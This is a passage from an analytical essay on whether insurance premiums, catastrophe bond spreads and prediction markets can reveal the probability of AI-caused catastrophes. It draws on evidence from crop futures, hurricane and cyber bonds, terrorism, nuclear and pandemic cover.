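The effect disappears if people can insure before the news arrives. Research cited by Hatchondo found unusually heavy trading in interest-rate futures the day before scheduled Federal Reserve meetings, but not before two surprise rate cuts made between meetings in 2001, so some hedgers may have missed their chance. A regulator could therefore announce in advance when it will publish AI risk ratings, so that developers could buy multi-year cover beforehand. A catastrophe bond would protect a developer against a bad rating during its term if the coupon were fixed, but not if the coupon followed the proposed Catastrophic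 Risk Index.

The two firms also had no way to use the forecast to prevent harm. Suppose the named firm can now take precautions that cut its loss from 80 to 64. Before the forecast, each firm has an even chance of ending up with 100 or 36, which is worth 60 to it, the same as the pool. A warning that prevents more than a fifth of the loss leaves both better off, even though it ends their insurance. Gaballo and Ordonez, in *The Two Faces of Information*, study the same trade-off across a whole economy. Public information helps people protect themselves but weakens the insurance they get from markets, so even free and precise information can do net harm where market insurance works better.

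For AI catastrophes, preventing harm probably matters more than preserving insurance. In the milder Lloyd's blackout scenario, insurance would cover only about 9 percent of the loss, so a warning could prevent a great deal of harm while eliminating little insurance.

### A test in crop markets

In September 2011 the G20 governments launched the Agricultural Market Information System, a free public database of figures and forecasts for the production, stocks and trade of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. Wang's Duke University dissertation, *Information Transparency and Risk Sharing in Commodity Futures Markets* (2023), used the launch to test whether better public information makes hedging harder.

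Futures prices for the affected crops became more informative after the launch, explaining 45 percent of the variation in later cash prices, up from 27 percent before. For 18 other commodities, the figure fell from 38 to 33 percent.

Hedging also became more expensive. When farmers and other hedgers want to sell more futures, they must offer speculators a better return. After the launch, a one-standard-deviation increase in hedgers' net selling raised that return by 0.33 percentage points a week more than it had before, relative to the change in the other markets. Hedgers and financial traders both traded less. The increase in hedging costs was about five times as large in markets where many traders shared the positions. This fits the theory, because those markets had more risk sharing to lose.

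If better information had reduced hedgers' need for protection, Wang argues, the weaker demand should have made hedging cheaper. A second test used new American rules from 2009 on how oil and gas companies report their reserves. Hedging costs rose there too, although commercial hedgers did not noticeably trade less.

The eight affected contracts cover only four crops, since three are for kinds of wheat and three are for soybeans and soybean products. Another event affecting those crops after 2011 could have produced the same pattern. Comparing the eight contracts only with those for other agricultural commodities gave similar results, which partly addresses this concern.

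Public information can also make trading easier, because people are more willing to trade when they don't fear that the other side knows more. Wang found only weak evidence of this effect in commodity markets. The effect would probably be stronger in a market for AI risk, where developers know far more than the insurers and investors who would cover them. Insurers refuse much of this risk partly because they understand it poorly, so at present they would probably sell more cover if developers published more information.

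### Why forecasters need hedgers

A farmer who sells wheat futures accepts slightly less than the price she expects at harvest, because the buyer wants to be paid for taking the risk. If more farmers hedge, the futures price falls further, even though nobody expects a larger harvest. Economists call this hedging pressure. Hedgers buy disaster claims rather than sell them, so they push the price up. If Congress required AI developers to double their cover and investors supplied no more money, the price of a claim might rise from 6 cents to 8 even if the danger stayed the same.

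A forecasting market without hedgers may have no trades at all if everyone in it trades only to profit from private information. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, trade and common knowledge*, proved this for rational traders who have already shared their risks as well as they can. Such a trader should refuse a bet she is offered, because the other person's willingness to make it is evidence that it is a bad bet for her.

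In the example, two people consider an even bet. Each has a private clue that seems to give them a two-in-three chance of winning. But both can work out which clues would make the other person refuse. Once they rule those out, the only case left in which both would accept is one where the true odds are even, so anyone who dislikes risk at all declines.

The theorem assumes that traders agree on how to interpret new evidence, even if they started with different beliefs. AI experts often don't agree on this, so some of them might still bet. Disagreement can even lead people to spend too much on forecasting. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run, where learning which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. Several owners who each expect to win $90 would split the cost. Overspending is less of a worry for AI catastrophes, where a good forecast could be worth billions.

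Research also has to be profitable. If a price already contained everything worth knowing, nobody would pay to find out more, but then nobody's research would have reached the price in the first place. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, conclude that prices must contain some noise, so that informed traders can profit from people who know less. In their model the noise comes from random changes in the supply of an asset, and hedgers could have the same effect by buying and selling for reasons unrelated to the forecast. The share of informed traders' knowledge that the price fails to reveal is

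(e^(2 × a × c) − 1) ÷ n

where a is traders' dislike of risk, c is the cost of research, and n compares the uncertainty that research can resolve with the uncertainty it cannot. Suppose a × c is 0.05. If research can resolve half of the uncertainty, n is 1 and the price misses about 11 percent of what informed traders know. If it can resolve only a sixth, as might be true of an unprecedented disaster, n is 0.2 and the price misses 53 percent.

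The formula does not depend on the amount of noise. More hedging would make the price noisier, but it would also make research more profitable and attract just enough informed traders to cancel the extra noise, as long as some traders remain uninformed. The model assumes that returns follow a bell curve, which poorly describes a claim that pays nothing in almost every year. Its figures are therefore only illustrative for AI risk, but somebody still has to pay for the research.

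Hedgers are good candidates to bear trading losses because they get protection in return. A hospital that pays 6 cents for a claim worth 2 cents loses 4 cents on average, but it is compensated if its systems fail. Recreational bettors get no such protection. Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) warns that they may leave if they believe they are always trading against insiders, which would make the market less liquid. A market's sponsor can also bear the losses, as with Hanson's automatic trader.

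A regulator could reduce the distortion from hedgers by watching how prices change. In Milgrom and Stokey's model, once people have finished hedging, later price changes depend only on new information, not on traders' wealth or caution. But in practice hedgers never quite finish, particularly if the law changes how much cover they need.

### Who may profit from a disaster

Insurance law generally requires an insurable interest, which means the buyer must stand to lose from the insured event. A utility can insure against a blackout caused by malware, but a former engineer who knows that the utility's control rooms are easy to hack cannot, so the premium may never reflect what she knows. A homeowner who would lose the food in his freezer can buy cover, but he probably knows nothing about malware.

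A prediction market would let the engineer trade on what she knows, but it would also let the hackers trade. In the automatic market described earlier, with b set at $10,000 and a starting price of 0.5 percent, an attacker could push the price to 50 percent before causing the blackout. He would win $46,052 if the attack succeeded and lose $6,881 if it failed. That is a poor reward for months of work by a skilled team. But to make honest research on the power grid worth about $12,800, the sponsor would have to raise b to $1 million, which would raise the attacker's profit to $4.6 million.

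An attacker who bought that many claims would also give a warning, since a jump in the market's forecast from 0.5 to 50 percent should alarm every utility in the region. He could trade less to stay hidden, but he would win less. He might already be able to profit by betting against the utilities' shares, in which case the market would add to an existing temptation.

People with advance knowledge of violence have apparently used such markets. In April 2026 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing an army sergeant, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, of betting on Polymarket using classified information about an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to Finance Magnates' *Inside the Prediction Markets*, he staked about $33,000 and reportedly made about $400,000. Bets like these can make a price more accurate, but these could also have warned Maduro.

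The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these contracts in the United States, can ban those that involve terrorism, assassination, war or illegal activity, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)*. It could probably ban a contract on an AI-assisted attack on the grid, but perhaps not one on an accidental AI failure.

SBC News (2026) reported that Polymarket's new rules bar people from trading on an event if they have confidential information about it or enough influence to affect it. This is a sensible way to protect other traders and remove a motive for harm, but applied to AI, it would exclude most of the people who know whether a developer's models are dangerous. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* lists the public value of trading by better-informed people among the questions for regulators.

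A forecasting panel could avoid much of this conflict by paying employees of AI companies at most $1,000 each under a scoring rule. It could then use some of their knowledge without offering anyone millions of dollars for a disaster, though their employers would still have to let them answer.

Insurance limits the payment to the buyer's actual loss, so the buyer cannot profit from an incident and is less tempted to let one happen. A catastrophe bond that pays when a measurement crosses a threshold has no such limit. A developer might collect $100 million after an incident that cost it almost nothing, which would give it less reason to prevent the next one.

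### Why the evidence stays private

An insurer that has learned to recognize careless developers can use that knowledge to win better customers than its competitors do, but would lose this advantage by publishing it. A company that has had an accident has a stronger reason for secrecy, because a frank report could help the people who sue it.

Cyberattacks show how far this can go. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than sixty people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. After an attack, the victim's lawyers often hire the technical investigators. This can keep the findings out of court, because American law protects many communications made for legal advice and documents prepared for expected lawsuits. Lawyers coordinated the response to more than 4,000 cyber incidents in 2018.

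To preserve that protection, lawyers frequently tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and they restrict who in the company can see the findings. They routinely refuse to give written material to insurers or regulators. Increasingly, they tell investigators not to write a final report at all. The insurer then pays a claim without learning which security measure failed, and forecasters have no report to use later.

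Insurers helped create this problem. Legal costs were among the largest expenses of early data breaches, so insurers encouraged victims to involve lawyers quickly. This was a reasonable way to limit the cost of each claim, but it made later claims harder to predict. The interviews are good evidence that these practices are common, though they don't measure how much worse insurers' estimates have become.

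AI developers would face the same incentives after a serious incident. Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping the incident response confidential whether or not lawyers run it, while requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence. An AI developer might have to hand over activity logs and a description of the failure but could keep its internal discussion private. This seems better than making everything public, which would give companies even more reason to write nothing down.

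Publishing an official forecast can also make a market less informative. *Good disclosure, bad disclosure* (Goldstein and Yang, 2019) models traders who combine public information with their own. If a regulator publishes a rough estimate of what she hopes to learn from the price, traders rely more on her estimate and less on their private information. If she publishes what she already knows well, their trading reveals more about what she doesn't know.

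Suppose a regulator has inspected a laboratory's security but doesn't know how quickly its competitors would copy a dangerous AI system. She should publish the inspection results and let the price reflect what traders know about the competitors. In the model, publishing the wrong information does net harm only when the market is very good at combining private information. The market for a thinly traded AI bond would not be, so for now a regulator should worry more about publishing too little.

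### Losses missing from the price

Insurers put limits on their policies so that one claim cannot ruin them. But losses above the limit then have no effect on the premium. Suppose a developer has $300 million of cover and could cause three kinds of accident:

| Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss | Insurer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $300 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $10 million | $300,000 |
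| 0.01% | $1 trillion | $100 million | $30,000 |
| Total | | $113 million | $3.33 million |

Suppose the trillion-dollar catastrophe becomes ten times as likely. The developer's total expected loss rises ninefold, to about $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment rises by only 8 percent, to $3.6 million. A regulator could easily mistake such a small increase for a normal change in the insurance market. If the policy excluded catastrophes, the premium would not change.

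A forecaster would learn much more from the price of cover that pays only when damage exceeds a high threshold. Suppose a contract pays $100 million if a developer causes more than $100 billion of damage. Its expected payment, divided by $100 million, is the probability of such an accident. But a developer worth $10 billion has little reason to buy this cover, because damage that large would already have bankrupted it. The government could buy a small amount to obtain a price, but that price would still include a risk loading and would not reflect the risk of disasters after which nobody could pay.

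Like a court-award bond, a liability insurance premium depends on what courts decide. Suppose AI accidents become twice as likely, but a new law halves victims' chance of winning in court. The expected payment on the developer's liability policy stays the same, so the premium does not reflect the increased risk of accidents.

### Where one helps the other

Before selling a policy, an insurer asks about past incidents and may inspect the customer's systems to learn what it would be covering. It later records which customers make claims. A forecaster needs much of the same information. Insurers could give a public body these records without customers' names, and the law could require them to if competition made them reluctant. A shared record would be especially useful for accidents too rare for any one insurer to see often.

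Good forecasts can also make insurance cheaper, because insurers charge extra when a probability is vague. Even a modest reduction in that charge would let developers buy more protection for the same money.

People with money at stake have a reason to estimate carefully, and sometimes a reason to publish what they learn. In an example from Hirshleifer, someone learns before anyone else that a harvest will be good. She spends her wealth of 200 on claims that cost 0.3 each and pay out if the harvest is good. When the news becomes public, the price of the claims rises to 0.5 and her wealth rises to 333, so once she has bought them she wants everyone to know.

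An investor who discovered that a laboratory's security was poor could similarly bet against its catastrophe bond and then publish the evidence. The regulator would learn about the problem without paying for the investigation. A false rumor might be just as profitable until somebody checked it, so the regulator would need to see the evidence as well as the bond's price.

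## Evidence from catastrophe bond prices

Natural disaster bonds are the most favorable case for extracting a forecast from the price of a rare loss. Scientists have long records of storms and earthquakes, specialist firms model the damage, and investors have traded the bonds since the 1990s. The market passed $66 billion for the first time in November 2026, and *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026* (Evans, 2026) reports more than $20 billion in new bonds that year. If regulators could learn little from these prices beyond what the models already show, they should expect to learn even less from the price of an AI catastrophe bond.

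Catastrophe bonds trade less often than the market's size suggests. According to Morningstar, most catastrophe bond funds buy new bonds and hold them because resale trading is usually expensive. *Seasonality in catastrophe bonds and market-implied catastrophe arrival frequencies* (Herrmann and Hibbeln, 2021) uses official trading records covering 134 bonds between January 2015 and March 2017. Those records contain 1,537 daily prices, or about 11 per bond.

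### The number in the prospectus

The modeling firm's estimate of expected loss appears in the bond's prospectus and normally doesn't change over the bond's life. Investors rely on it heavily. In Herrmann and Hibbeln's data, each additional percentage point of expected loss at issuance was associated with a spread about 1.9 percentage points higher.

If the firm estimates the expected loss at 2 percent when it is actually 3 percent, investors who accept that estimate will set the spread too low. A regulator who subtracted the loading from the spread perfectly would still get the 2 percent stated in the prospectus.

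The price adds to the modeling firm's forecast only if investors know something the firm missed. The natural test is whether, among bonds with the same modeled loss, those with higher spreads later lose more money. This is hard to test because few bonds ever lose anything, so researchers have mostly looked for indirect evidence.

### Predicting the number of hurricanes

Chang, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Catastrophe bond spread and hurricane arrival frequency*, used bond spreads to predict the number of hurricanes. They combined the spreads on newly issued bonds from June 1997 to March 2013 with climate variables that forecasters already use, such as long-term temperature patterns in the Atlantic. Adding the spreads reduced prediction errors by about 3 percent on data they had not used to fit the model.

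With this improvement, a forecaster who is typically wrong by two hurricanes a year would be wrong by 1.94. The data cover only about 16 hurricane seasons, so one or two unusual years could create or erase a difference that small. The comparison was also with climate variables rather than the modeling firms' own estimates. Since spreads follow those estimates closely, some or all of the improvement may have come from the firms' research.

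Even a perfect hurricane count would leave out most of what matters to a bondholder, because she could lose her whole investment to one hurricane that hits Miami but loses nothing to those that stay at sea. Chang and colleagues expect the spreads to become more useful as trading grows. That is possible, since the market is more than five times as large as it was in 2011, but growth does not necessarily add information about storms.

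### Prices and the storm season

There is much better evidence that investors understand when hurricanes happen. American hurricanes are common in August and September and almost unknown from December to May. A bond's spread should therefore be high just before the season and low just after it. Herrmann and Hibbeln tested this on 386 bonds issued between 2002 and 2017, using quarterly quotes from dealers. They adjusted each bond's expected loss for the time of year:

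adjusted expected loss = yearly expected loss × storm seasons still to come ÷ years left

For example, a hurricane bond might have a yearly expected loss of 2 percent and expire at the end of May. On June 1, with a full season and a full year left, the adjusted figure is 2 percent. By October 1, about 79 percent of the season's risk has passed and eight months remain, so the adjusted figure is 2% × 0.206 ÷ 0.667, or 0.6 percent. On December 1, it is almost zero.

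This adjustment explained 33 percent of the changes in individual bonds' spreads, and up to 47 percent for bonds that covered only one kind of disaster. In the smaller set of actual trades, it explained 62 percent of the changes for those bonds.

Herrmann and Hibbeln then worked backwards, looking for the storm timing that would best explain the dealers' quotes. They compared the result with the timing used by the modeling firm AIR:

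| Period | Share of US hurricanes in AIR's model | Share implied by bond prices |
|---|---|---|
| June | 3.6% | 0% |
| July to September | 75.8% | 77.1% |
| October and November | 20.3% | 21.2% |
| December to May | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The match is close, but the method has limits. Few hurricane bonds expire between July and November, so Herrmann and Hibbeln had to average over several months and could not check whether investors knew that September is almost three times as dangerous as July. The prices also implied that 1.6 percent of hurricanes strike in January, whereas AIR's model has none in that month.

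With financial conditions included, the implied timing explained 68 percent of the changes in hurricane spreads, compared with 67 percent for AIR's timing. The implied timing had an advantage because it was chosen to fit the same quotes.

Prices of European wind bonds imply that 37 percent of the risk falls between July and September, when AIR's winter storm model shows none. Herrmann and Hibbeln think this is probably because many of these bonds also cover summer hail and thunderstorms. Investors had priced a risk that the winter storm model left out, but anyone could have found it by reading the contracts.

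### Why the level of risk is harder

Market participants know when hurricane season is, and even storms too weak to trigger a bond provide evidence about its timing. The yearly probability of a trigger is harder to estimate because it depends on a few extreme storms, most of which are absent from the historical record. Timing is also easier to extract from prices, because the same bond's price can be compared in June and December. Much of the loading is the same on both dates, so it largely cancels out.

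Herrmann and Hibbeln's method cannot test whether the level of expected loss is right, because it takes each bond's yearly expected loss from the modeling firm. If the firms had put every expected loss at half its true value, the estimated timing would be unchanged and the estimated multiple would be twice as high. They also excluded bonds that had lost money or whose price had fallen sharply because of a disaster. This was reasonable for studying seasons, but the results therefore cannot show whether investors anticipated the losses.

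Seasonal patterns can also make prices seem to predict losses better than they do. *Do CAT Bond Yields Predict Future Catastrophic Events?* compares the market's average spread with losses from American weather disasters in 743 weeks between 2010 and 2024. Higher spreads weakly predicted larger losses, but only up to about six weeks ahead. A spread one percentage point higher was associated with an estimated $1.62 billion in extra losses two weeks later. That figure overstates the effect on average losses, which would be closer to $500 million a week, because the statistical method allows for the 70 percent of weeks that had no large disaster.

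The chapter controls for the season by including the week number, from 1 to 52, as a variable. This can capture a steady rise or fall in losses through the year, but not a peak in September. The estimates show losses falling as the year goes on, although the costliest disasters came in mid-September on average. Since spreads are highest shortly before the hurricane season, some of their apparent forecasting power may reflect the time of year.

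A similar problem affects a successful forecast by the consultancy Lane Financial. In October 2025 it raised its estimate of that year's return on catastrophe bonds from 8.5 to 10.5 percent, because prices pointed to lower hurricane losses. Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market expected total return just 6% for 2026* (2026) calls the change prescient, and one index of bond funds did return about 10 percent. But by AIR's figures, 80 percent of a normal season's hurricane risk has passed by the end of September. Prices had presumably risen because the dangerous months were over. (Late that October, Hurricane Melissa devastated Jamaica and triggered the country's own catastrophe bond.)

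An AI catastrophe bond would have no equivalent of hurricane season. Investors would have to estimate the level of the risk, and the evidence from hurricane bonds is weakest on whether they can do that.

### After Katrina and the financial crisis

Spreads on hurricane bonds rose significantly after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Gürtler, Hibbeln and Winkelvos (2016), in *The Impact of the Financial Crisis and Natural Catastrophes on CAT Bonds*, studied resale prices from 2002 to 2012 and found that spreads rose mainly because investors charged more for each percentage point of modeled loss. They suggest that investors had stopped trusting the models. If so, part of the increase reflected investors' own forecast that losses would be higher than the models predicted.

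In Bodoff and Gan's study of new bonds, by contrast, the increase after Katrina looked more like a charge for scarce capital. The two studies used different prices and methods, so both could be partly right. In either case, the increase came too late to warn of Katrina.

The financial crisis also raised spreads, though it did not make hurricanes more likely. Gürtler and colleagues found that catastrophe bond spreads moved with corporate bond spreads, and more closely during the crisis. In Herrmann and Hibbeln's data, catastrophe bond spreads rose by about 0.4 percentage points for each one-point rise in corporate spreads. At that rate, a 10-point rise in corporate spreads would add about 4 points to catastrophe bond spreads, which is more than the average catastrophe bond's expected loss of 2.6 percent.

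Some of this increase reflected a real danger that banks would fail. Before the crisis, many bonds relied on a bank to guarantee the return on their collateral, and when Lehman Brothers collapsed, investors in several bonds were exposed to its failure. Someone who read the higher spreads in 2008 as a hurricane forecast would therefore have mistaken concern about banks for a higher risk of hurricanes. Issuers have since moved to safer collateral arrangements.

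Tomunen (2021) finds that the extra return for bearing disaster risk depends on how much the financial firms bearing it value an additional dollar. When those firms are short of capital, they require a higher return for the same risk. The extra return has fallen in recent years and reacts less to disasters, which suggests that these firms can now raise outside money more easily.

Difficulty in reselling the bonds explains only a small part of the spread. Zhao and Yu estimated in *Measuring the liquidity impact on catastrophe bond spreads* (2019) that this difficulty accounted for 0.68 percentage points of the average spread of 7.17 percentage points between 2002 and 2016.

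### Hard and soft markets

Insurers call a market hard when cover is scarce and expensive, and soft when it is plentiful and cheap. Hurricane Ian began the last hard market. Within two weeks of the storm in 2022, an index of catastrophe bond funds had fallen 6.1 percent, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Cat bond funds slide further 1.2%*. Investors then demanded much higher spreads, earned double-digit returns for three years running, and put more money into the market. The average multiple on new bonds, as Artemis calculates it, rose and fell accordingly:

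| Second quarter of | Average multiple | Expected loss implied by a 7% spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.23 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 4.82 | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 3.14 | 2.2% |
| 2026 | 2.29 | 3.1% |

The same 7 percent spread could therefore correspond to twice as much modeled risk in 2026 as in 2023. Calculating the current multiple requires the modeling firms' estimates of expected losses.

At the end of 2025, Lane Financial used a multiple of 2.13 for its forecast, which is a spread of 5.45 percent divided by an expected loss of 2.56 percent. Artemis reports that multiples for 2026 were at or below their lowest level in the previous 25 years. Past soft markets lasted about four years, from 2002 to 2005 and from 2013 to 2017, while hard markets tended to last two or three. There is no reason to think hurricane and earthquake risk follows the same cycle.

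*Catastrophe bond market coupon falls 4.5% in August* (Artemis, 2026) reports that the average expected loss in August 2026 was the highest since the investment manager Plenum began its records in 2010. Even so, spreads fell by 9.5 percent in September (*Cat bond risk spreads fall 9.5% in September*, Evans, 2026). *Cat bond risk spreads fall further in November* (Evans, 2026) reports that spreads reached a nine-year low in October and fell again in November, apart from a slight increase in the last week.

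Spreads normally fall in autumn, so much of that decline was seasonal. Comparing similar times of year removes most of this effect. Artemis reports that the average spread was 4.88 percent in late November 2025, after that year's hurricane season. By October 2026 it was already lower, even though the 2026 season had not quite ended. Investors were accepting less compensation for bonds with higher modeled risk.

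The supply of investors' money can also hide the seasonal pattern. Spreads usually rise in the first months of the year as the next hurricane season approaches. In February 2026, however, the market's total yield rose only from 8.87 to 8.91 percent, because sponsors were selling new bonds at lower spreads, according to Artemis' *Cat bond issuance price pressure flattens market yield, widening less pronounced* (2026). *Cat bond risk spreads may decrease 10% in 2027* (Willard, 2026) reports that Plenum executives think spreads may fall another 10 percent in 2027. This is presumably a forecast about the supply of money, since nobody can predict the 2027 hurricane season so far ahead.

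### Cyber bonds became cheaper

Cyber bonds, the closest existing equivalent of an AI bond, first reached the main institutional market in 2023, so investors had no record of past losses on them. Beazley's bonds had multiples above 10 in 2024, but its next bonds, sold in late 2025 to cover 2026, had multiples of 5.1 to 8.5. Chubb's fell from 6.7 to 5.4. The average for property catastrophe bonds in 2025 was 2.97, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best reported by Artemis.

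Artemis calculates that the average expected loss on Beazley's bonds rose from 1.15 to 1.39 percent while the average spread fell from 12.25 to 8.83 percent. An observer who applied the 2024 multiple to the new spread would have estimated an expected loss of 0.82 percent and concluded that risk had fallen by more than a quarter, although modeled risk had risen by a fifth.

Executives at Gallagher Securities, which arranges such bonds, said the extra charge for novelty had disappeared. AM Best thinks it has shrunk but may not be gone. AM Best also suggests that multiples may have fallen because Beazley and Chubb gave investors more information about their customers and models. If so, some investors may have feared in 2024 that the true expected loss was well above 1.15 percent and later changed their minds. The fall in price would then contain information about risk, but nobody could tell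 how much from the price alone.

It would be hard to argue that cyber bonds became cheaper because attacks had become less of a problem. In the wider US cyber insurance market, claims and related costs rose to 53 percent of premiums in 2025, the highest since the wave of ransomware attacks during the pandemic, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026). Part of that rise came from insurers charging less, and ordinary claims are a poor guide to the rare attacks that would trigger a bond.

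The multiples on the first AI catastrophe bonds would probably fall in the same way. If they started at 10 and fell to 6 as investors got used to the bonds, the spread would fall by 40 percent with no change in the modeled risk. A developer might then cite the lower spread as proof that its safety work had succeeded.

### Modeled losses and actual losses

Catastrophe bonds have lost an average of 0.84 percent a year, compared with a modeled expected loss of 2.31 percent in mid-2026, according to Artemis' *Cat bond yields indicate pricing normalisation rather than a structural shift* (2026). This comparison slightly overstates the gap because bonds used to be less risky, but the average modeled expected loss from 2010 to 2024 was still 1.92 percent, more than twice the actual losses.

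Etzion, Kypraios and Forgues (2019), in *Employing Finance in Pursuit of the Sustainable Development Goals*, examined all the catastrophe bonds issued up to March 2016. They concluded that the models used to predict losses had overestimated them and performed no better than guesswork. They also found that yields depended mainly on outside conditions, such as investor demand and the money available to insurers, rather than on the odds of a payout.

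Most research on these bonds, by contrast, finds that expected loss is the main influence on spreads. The two findings may be compatible, because riskier bonds pay more than safer ones on any given day, but the amount investors charge for the same risk can double or halve over a few years.

The low losses are weaker evidence against the models than they appear. About three quarters of the market's exposure is to American hurricanes, so the record depends on a few storms. If the only danger were a hurricane that had a 1 in 10 chance of striking each year and would destroy 20 percent of the market's value, the true expected loss would be 2 percent a year. Two or three such storms would be expected over 25 years, but there would be a 27 percent chance of one or none. If only one struck, losses would average 0.8 percent a year, and an accurate model would seem to have overestimated the risk by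 a factor of two and a half.

Someone who starts out thinking the true chance is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 20 should, after seeing one storm in 25 years, put the probability of the lower figure at about 65 percent. So even if the risk never changes, 25 years of data shift her estimate only modestly. In reality the climate, building standards and the mix of bonds all change, which makes the early years less relevant to today's risk. Etzion and colleagues accept that nobody can strictly prove the models wrong.

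Loss models can be tested sooner on the riskiest bonds. Artemis reports that modeled expected losses on bonds issued in the second quarter of 2026 ranged from 0.13 to 13.09 percent a year. If each loss wiped out the whole bond, the safest bond would have a loss about once in 770 years and the riskiest about once in 8. Three decades of trading are enough to start checking models of losses that happen about every 8 years, but for the rarest losses investors have to trust that a model that works for ordinary storms also works for storms nobody has seen.

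## Evidence from terrorism, nuclear, pandemic and sovereign default cover

Hurricane bonds have good loss models, private investors who bear the whole loss, and collateral that guarantees payment. Cover for other extreme events often lacks one of these. The government may carry part of the loss, the seller may fail in the same disaster, or the cover may be unavailable.

Ignoring all loadings, the fair price of a claim that pays $100 if a disaster with a 1 percent chance happens is $1. If the government promises to pay $80 of the $100, an insurer can break even by charging 20 cents. If there is only an even chance that the seller could pay, a buyer should offer no more than 50 cents. If nobody sells the claim, there is no price. Someone who read the 20-cent and 50-cent prices as probabilities would get 0.2 percent and 0.5 percent, although the chance of disaster is 1 percent in every case.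 A price at the wrong level can still be useful if it rises when the danger rises, or if it is higher for the more dangerous of two contracts.

### Terrorism

Before September 2001, Chicago's O'Hare airport paid about $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. After the attacks, insurers would sell it only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year. The annual premium therefore rose from 0.017 percent of the cover to 4.6 percent. If those rates were the annual probability of a total loss, they would mean one such loss every 6,000 years before the attacks and one every 22 years after.

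Neither figure is a believable forecast. Before the attacks, insurers mostly covered terrorism inside ordinary property policies, with little thought about the risk. Afterwards they had huge claims to pay, reinsurers were withdrawing, and the airport could not operate without cover. The price moved in the right direction because insurers had learned that an attack could be far larger than they had assumed, but everyone else had learned this from the attacks too. Many other buyers could not get cover at any price, and a refusal does not indicate whether the yearly risk is closer to 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50.

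The federal backstop of 2002 led insurers to price terrorism cover again, but the prices now reflected only the part of a loss that insurers would bear themselves. Suppose an insurer has $1 billion of premiums in the relevant lines, and an attack would cost it $700 million before federal help. It would pay $300 million, made up of a $200 million deductible and a fifth of the remaining $500 million. If the attack has a 1 percent chance, the insurer's expected payment is $3 million. Someone who divided that by the full $700 million loss would infer a 0.43 percent chance of attack. An insurer a tenth as large, facing the same loss, would have a $20 million deductible and an expected payment of $1.56 million, so the inferred chance would be 0.22 percent.

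The subsidy therefore distorts both the price level and comparisons between insurers. Comparing one insurer's prices for two buildings is more reliable. Insurers charge more in Manhattan than in a small town, which probably ranks the risks correctly. The price of terrorism cover fell in the years after 2002, possibly because insurers thought attacks were less likely, because capital had returned, or because insurers had come to rely on the government. No one has tested whether these premiums were accurate, and the Treasury did not certify any attack for payment in the program's first twenty years.

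### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear operators can buy liability cover because it is capped. Clean Energy Wire's *Costs of nuclear disaster exceed international limit of liability hundred- to thousandfold* (2017) reports a study for the electricity supplier Greenpeace Energy, which put compulsory cover in most European countries at between €380 million and €1 billion and the cost of a major accident at up to €430 billion. The highest limit is less than a quarter of one percent of that maximum cost, so the premium could hardly reflect the size of the worst accidents. The early American indemnity fee was no better as a forecast, since it depended only on a reactor's size. The discounts that American nuclear insurers give after engineering inspections may rank plants by their risk of ordinary accidents.

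Nobody sells unlimited cover, so its price has to be calculated. Günther, Karau and colleagues (2011), at the consultancy Versicherungsforen Leipzig, calculated a premium for German reactors in *Calculating a risk-appropriate insurance premium to cover third-party liability risks*. It ranged from €0.14 to €2.36 per kilowatt-hour, according to Wind-Works' *Nuclear Expensive and Uninsurable Say Studies*. Even the lowest figure would have roughly doubled the cost of electricity from a new plant.

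A large reactor generates about 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so it would pay between €1.4 billion and €23.6 billion. The accident probability at which the insurer would break even depends on how much damage one assumes:

| Premium per kilowatt-hour | Accident costs €430 billion | Accident costs €6 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| €0.14 | 1 in 310 a year | 1 in 4,300 a year |
| €2.36 | 1 in 18 a year | 1 in 250 a year |

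The world has about 440 reactors. If each had a 1 in 18 chance of such a disaster every year, there would be about 24 a year. Even at 1 in 4,300, there would be a €6 trillion accident about once a decade. Most of the premium must therefore pay for something other than expected loss, presumably the cost of having that much money ready in time.

In *The external costs of nuclear power*, the consultancy CE Delft put the cost of a plant's uninsured risks at only several million euros a year if people are indifferent to risk, and dozens of times more if they are risk-averse. A cost of €5 million a year would come to €0.0005 per kilowatt-hour for the reactor above, or 1/280 of the lowest Leipzig figure. CE Delft admits that researchers know very little about how risk-averse people are.

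pv magazine's *True cost of nuclear examined in new study* (2011) notes that the Leipzig premium is fictitious. The German Renewable Energy Federation, whose members compete with nuclear power, commissioned the study. An insurer that quoted €0.14 would lose money if it had underestimated the danger, whereas a consultant would not. The study's range of premiums contains no market information, and severe accidents are too rare to test it.

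### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank issued two classes of bonds to provide money to poor countries if a pandemic struck. The terms below come from the World Bank (2017), and the modeled figures come from Artemis. LIBOR was then the standard interest rate for loans between banks.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $225 million | $95 million |
| Diseases | Flu, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and related viruses, three other fevers |
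| Modeled chance of any loss, per year | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Modeled expected loss, per year | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Coupon above LIBOR | 6.5% | 11.1% |

The model's figures imply an average payout of 73 percent of Class A and 82 percent of Class B. Someone who ignored the loading would divide the coupons by those shares and infer yearly payout probabilities of 9 percent for Class A and 13.5 percent for Class B. Ranking the two classes by coupon gives the correct order, but investors had seen the model's ranking before they bid.

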